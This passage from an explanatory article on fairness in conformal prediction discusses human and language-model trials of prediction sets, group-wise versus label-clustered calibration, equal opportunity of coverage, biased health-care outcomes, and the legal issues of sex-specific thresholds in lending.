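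The measure of benefit is an odds ratio. If participants are right 75% of the time without help, their odds of a correct answer are 3 to 1. If prediction sets raise their accuracy to 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the odds ratio is 4/3, or 1.33. Cresswell and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for each group, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, and divided the largest by the smallest. With pooled calibration, the odds ratio was 1.34 for images of younger people and 1.06 for images of people of unknown age. Dividing 1.34 by 1.06 gives 1.26, so the odds ratio was 26% larger for images of younger people.

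| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 26% |
| | By group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 51% |
| | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 11% |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 12% |
| | By group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 33% |
| | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 34% |
| Speech | Pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1% |
| | By group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 28% |
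| | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 2% |

Calibration by group made coverage more equal but the benefit less equal in all three tasks. For images of people over 65, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with help than without it, although this decrease was not statistically significant.

The inequality figures are noisy. Each treatment produced about 1,250 answers per sex in the biography and speech tasks. If three quarters of the answers are right, chance alone would produce an average inequality of about 11%, so the 12% for pooled biographies may be due to chance. The figures of 33% and 28% are about two standard errors from zero. In the biography task, calibration by sex changed which sex benefited more. The odds ratios were 1.46 for women and 1.63 for men with pooled sets, and 1.91 for women and 1.44 for men with sets calibrated by sex. That shift is about three standard errors, so there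 is stronger evidence for the change in who benefits than for the increase in inequality. Three separate tasks agree, which makes the overall finding more credible than any one of them would.

### Set size as the explanation

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to set size. To equalize coverage, calibration by group adds labels to the sets of a group that is hard for the model to classify and removes labels from those of an easy group. Short sets, especially those with a single label, help participants most, so calibration by group benefits the easy group and harms the hard one.

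*Beyond Procedure*, a later study by the same research group, used the same image data and reported results by age. After calibration by group, the average set shrank from 2.17 to 1.62 labels for younger people and grew from 2.91 to 4.31 for people over 65. The share of sets with a single label rose from 50% to 67% for the younger group and fell from 19% to zero for the older group.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalized set size, meaning the same average number of labels in every group, or an equal share of single-label sets. But set size can't fully explain the inequality. In the biography task, average-k sets were almost the same size for both sexes, yet inequality was as high as with calibration by sex. In the image task, average-k had a larger size gap than pooled calibration but less inequality. The trials randomly assigned participants to methods, but the methods changed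 coverage, set size and the choice of labels together, so the link between set size alone and inequality is a correlation.

Equal set sizes can also leave one group with many more misses. In *Beyond Procedure*, the sets from pooled calibration missed the true occupation for 15% of people over 65 and 5% of younger people. If the labels were diagnoses, a doctor who relied on the sets would be misled three times as often about older patients.

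Like equalized coverage, equalized set size compares whole groups, so it can hide differences between people with the same outcome. Suppose prediction sets average 1.4 labels for female teachers, 1.2 for male teachers, 2.4 for female surgeons and 2.2 for male surgeons. If 80% of the women but only 30% of the men are teachers, the overall averages are 1.6 for women and 1.9 for men, even though women have larger sets in both occupations. Gao and colleagues found such reversals in real biographies. Most disappeared after they reweighted the data so that the model's predictions had a similar distribution for both sexes.

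### Language models in place of people

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, which made it cheap to test more methods. GPT-4o-mini gave 60,000 answers for $0.82, whereas the earlier trials paid people £1,500 for 30,000. Each model received the same kind of question and prediction set as a participant and answered each question several times. The study repeated the three earlier tasks and added a fourth, in which the model chose a person's income from ten brackets, with race as the sensitive attribute.

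The table gives the inequality of benefit for five methods. "Label clusters" uses one threshold for each cluster of similar labels, and "group clusters" uses one for each cluster of similar groups. "Size limit" refers to backward conformal prediction, which limits the size of each set and lets the coverage level vary.

| Task | Pooled | By group | Label clusters | Group clusters | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
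| Images | 9.0% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Biographies | 6.9% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| Speech | 10.5% | 79.2% | 12.1% | 110.3% | 17.0% |
| Income | 19.4% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 23.1% | 19.7% |

Liu and colleagues validated the approach by comparing the first two columns with the human trials. In all three shared tasks, calibrating by group again produced more inequality than pooled calibration, but the amounts differed greatly between language models and people. In the speech task, for example, inequality rose from 11% to 79% with language models and from 1% to 28% with people.

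The agreement on biographies is weak evidence because it depends on a choice in the analysis. The statistical model from the human trials gave the reverse order, with 27.4% for pooled calibration and 9.9% for calibration by sex. Liu and colleagues then adjusted for how often the language model's answer came from the prediction set, which restored the human pattern. They justify this on the grounds that the language models relied heavily on the sets. But a set changes decisions partly through this reliance, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

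Many of the differences between methods in the table could also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.2 percentage points for biographies, but these seem to measure the precision of an average over 1,000 resamples of the data. If so, the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions is about 32 (√1000) times larger, or 5 to 8 points for biographies and 15 to 47 for speech.

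The language models were poor substitutes for people in two of the tasks. Without help, they identified 21% of the emotions and 15% of the income brackets, not far above the 12.5% and 10% expected from guessing. In the income task, sets calibrated by race contained 7.2 of the ten brackets on average. Inequality was slightly lower than with pooled sets, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, so there was little improvement that could differ between groups.

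Methods with smaller coverage gaps usually had larger set-size gaps. In the speech task, calibration by sex reduced the coverage gap from 5.6 points to 0.6 but increased the size gap from 0.04 labels to 0.58. Within each task, inequality tended to be higher for methods with smaller coverage gaps and lower for those with smaller size gaps, though each trend is based on only five methods. In the income task, calibration by group increased the coverage gap it was meant to reduce, from 3.2 to 3.9 points, and quadrupled the size gap.

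### Why clusters of labels did well

Label-clustered calibration gives labels of similar difficulty a common threshold, which applies to every group.

1. Set aside part of the calibration set (30% in these experiments) and describe each label by the quantiles of its conformity scores.
2. Put labels with similar quantiles into the same cluster.
3. On the rest of the calibration set, compute one threshold per cluster, with all groups pooled.
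4. For a new person, include each label whose score is at most the threshold of its cluster.

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference in average set size between two groups. It is the sum of three terms, which measure how much set sizes vary

- between labels in the same cluster
- between clusters
- between groups with the same true label.

Pooled calibration uses a single cluster, so easy and hard labels share a threshold and the first term can be large. Giving each label its own cluster makes the first term zero, but rare labels then get unreliable thresholds, which can make the second term large. Using a few clusters is a compromise. Thresholds that differ between groups can increase the third term, and label clustering avoids this by using the same thresholds for all groups.

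An upper bound doesn't prove that one method has a smaller gap than another. It also doesn't show that separate thresholds for each group must widen the gap, because a builder could choose them to make the average set sizes equal.

The experiments partly support the theory. In the biography task, the gap in prediction set size between women and men was 0.024 labels with two clusters, about half the 0.050 from pooled calibration. With ten clusters, one for each occupation, the gap was 0.057, larger than with pooled calibration, but the benefit was more equal, with an inequality of 3.1% compared to 6.9%. Label clustering had the lowest inequality of all five methods only in the income task. Pooled calibration did slightly better on images and speech, and the main advantage of label clustering is that it never did very badly in any task.

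### Which findings apply to equal opportunity of coverage

Neither study tested EOC, since both equalized coverage only between whole groups. When Gao and colleagues calibrated sets for biographies by sex, coverage for women and men in the same occupation still differed by up to 16 points. Chance probably inflated that figure, since it is the largest of many gaps. Even so, the sets that Cresswell and colleagues showed participants may well have violated EOC too.

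The objection that equal coverage may not lead to fair decisions applies fully to EOC. In the earlier lending example, coverage was equal at every outcome, but approval rates were very unequal.

The set-size explanation also applies here, but separately to each combination of group and label. If the model recognizes female surgeons less well than male surgeons, equal coverage among surgeons requires a higher threshold for women at that label. More women's sets will then include "surgeon", including those of women who are not surgeons. Thresholds for each combination are also noisier than thresholds for each group, which can create further differences in set size.

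The effect on average set size depends on how the model's errors are distributed, so the measured increases in inequality do not carry over. Suppose there are ten occupations, and raising the threshold for an occupation adds it to a further 10% of a group's sets.

- If the model is worse at recognizing women in all ten, women's sets grow by one label on average and men's don't grow.
- If it is worse at recognizing female surgeons and male teachers, each sex's sets grow by 0.1 labels, and the average sizes stay equally far apart.

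Calibration by sex cannot make the second kind of correction, because it moves the thresholds for all of a group's labels together.

There is some evidence that this correction can be made without enlarging the prediction sets much. Gao and colleagues' method, Tilted Mondrian, adds a constant to the conformity scores of the better-covered sex in an occupation and subtracts a constant from the scores of the other sex. It then calibrates by sex. Adding a constant θ to a score is equivalent to lowering the threshold by θ, so the method gives each sex its own threshold for each occupation, as BFQR does for salary bins. It reduced the largest coverage gap within an occupation from 16.1 to 9.0 points, while the average set grew by 0.012 labels. Nobody has tested whether decisions based on these sets are fairer.

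BFQR's thresholds vary with both the outcome and the group. The results for label clusters suggest that thresholds can vary with the outcome without making the benefit less equal. In the experiments, however, thresholds that varied with the group usually went with more inequality.

It is unclear how much of this holds for regression, because both studies used only classification. Someone who reads an income interval may act on its midpoint and ignore its width, or look only at the lower end. A wide interval would then affect decisions differently from a long list of labels.

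A direct trial of EOC would need another treatment with thresholds for each cell. It should also compare the benefit among people with the same true outcome, since a group's overall benefit can hide opposite effects at different outcomes. With ten occupations, the human trials had only about 125 answers for each combination of sex, occupation and treatment. Matching the trials' overall precision within each occupation would take roughly ten times as many participants.

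### When the recorded outcome is biased

The recorded outcome may reflect injustice, as in the earlier example of the underpaid woman, or may not be the outcome that matters. Wang and colleagues' experiments use health data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which records how much health care people used. Use depends on illness, but also on insurance, cost and access to a doctor.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health-care costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra care from 17.7%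 to 46.5%.

EOC would not reveal that recorded outcomes understate one group's needs. Suppose one group of patients visits the doctor as often as they need to, while another makes only six visits for every ten they need. Among people with six recorded visits, those in the first group needed six and those in the second needed ten. If everyone gets the interval from 4 to 8 visits, coverage of recorded visits is 100% in both groups, so EOC holds at this outcome. But the interval contains the number of visits needed for everyone in the first group and no one in the second. A clinic that offers extra care to people whose interval reaches nine visits would not offer it to any of these underserved patients.

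Other coverage criteria share this weakness, and so do measures of decision accuracy that rely on recorded labels. The remedy is to record a better outcome. With conformal prediction, only the calibration set needs this outcome, because the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. The outcome must be on the same scale as the model's predictions. With five outcome bins, two groups and the 290 people per cell suggested earlier for a 90% level, a clinic would have to assess the needs of 2,900 patients. The underserved group's intervals would probably become much wider, because the model would still be predicting use rather than need. The wider intervals would at least make the bias visible, and retraining the model on need would reduce it.

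### Different intervals for people with identical features

Using a separate threshold for each group can give a woman and a man different intervals even if their other features are identical. In the earlier worked example, they had the same base interval, but only the woman's final interval included salaries below $20,000. A lender who refuses anyone whose interval includes salaries that low would refuse her and accept him.

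This may be unlawful as well as hard to justify to the applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors from discriminating on the basis of sex "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". The Act doesn't mention prediction intervals, but in this example the woman's sex is the only reason for the different decision. A lender would need legal advice before using such thresholds.

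A defender of EOC can reply that a single threshold also does harm if it makes the intervals less reliable for low-earning women than for low-earning men. This is a good argument for telling decision makers about the difference in reliability, but a weaker one for basing loan decisions on that difference.

One alternative is the approach of Vadlamani and colleagues, whose common thresholds avoid the problem at the cost of larger sets.

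*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) requires that a person's prediction set would have been the same if their sensitive attribute, such as sex, had been different. For each candidate outcome, the method computes one score for the person as they are and another for the person as they would have been with the other sex. It then combines the two scores, for example by averaging them, and compares the result with a single pooled threshold. If the scores are 8 and 4, the average is 6 whichever sex the person is, so the decision to include the outcome is the same. The method still guarantees marginal coverage, but it doesn't aim to equalize coverage between groups among people with the same true outcome.

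It also needs a causal model of how sex affects the other features. The proof assumes that this model can recover a person's underlying traits exactly from their sex and features, and that those traits are independent of sex. Even then, a man and a woman with identical features may get different sets. If the causal model implies that a woman who works 30 hours a week would have worked 40 as a man, she gets the same set as a man who works 40 hours, which may differ from the set for a man who works 30.

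A lender can also compute the intervals without applicants' sex and use EOC only to audit them. The law must still allow the lender to record the sex of the people in the test data. If the audit finds a coverage gap between low-earning men and women, the lender can look for features that predict women's salaries better or collect more data on low-earning women.
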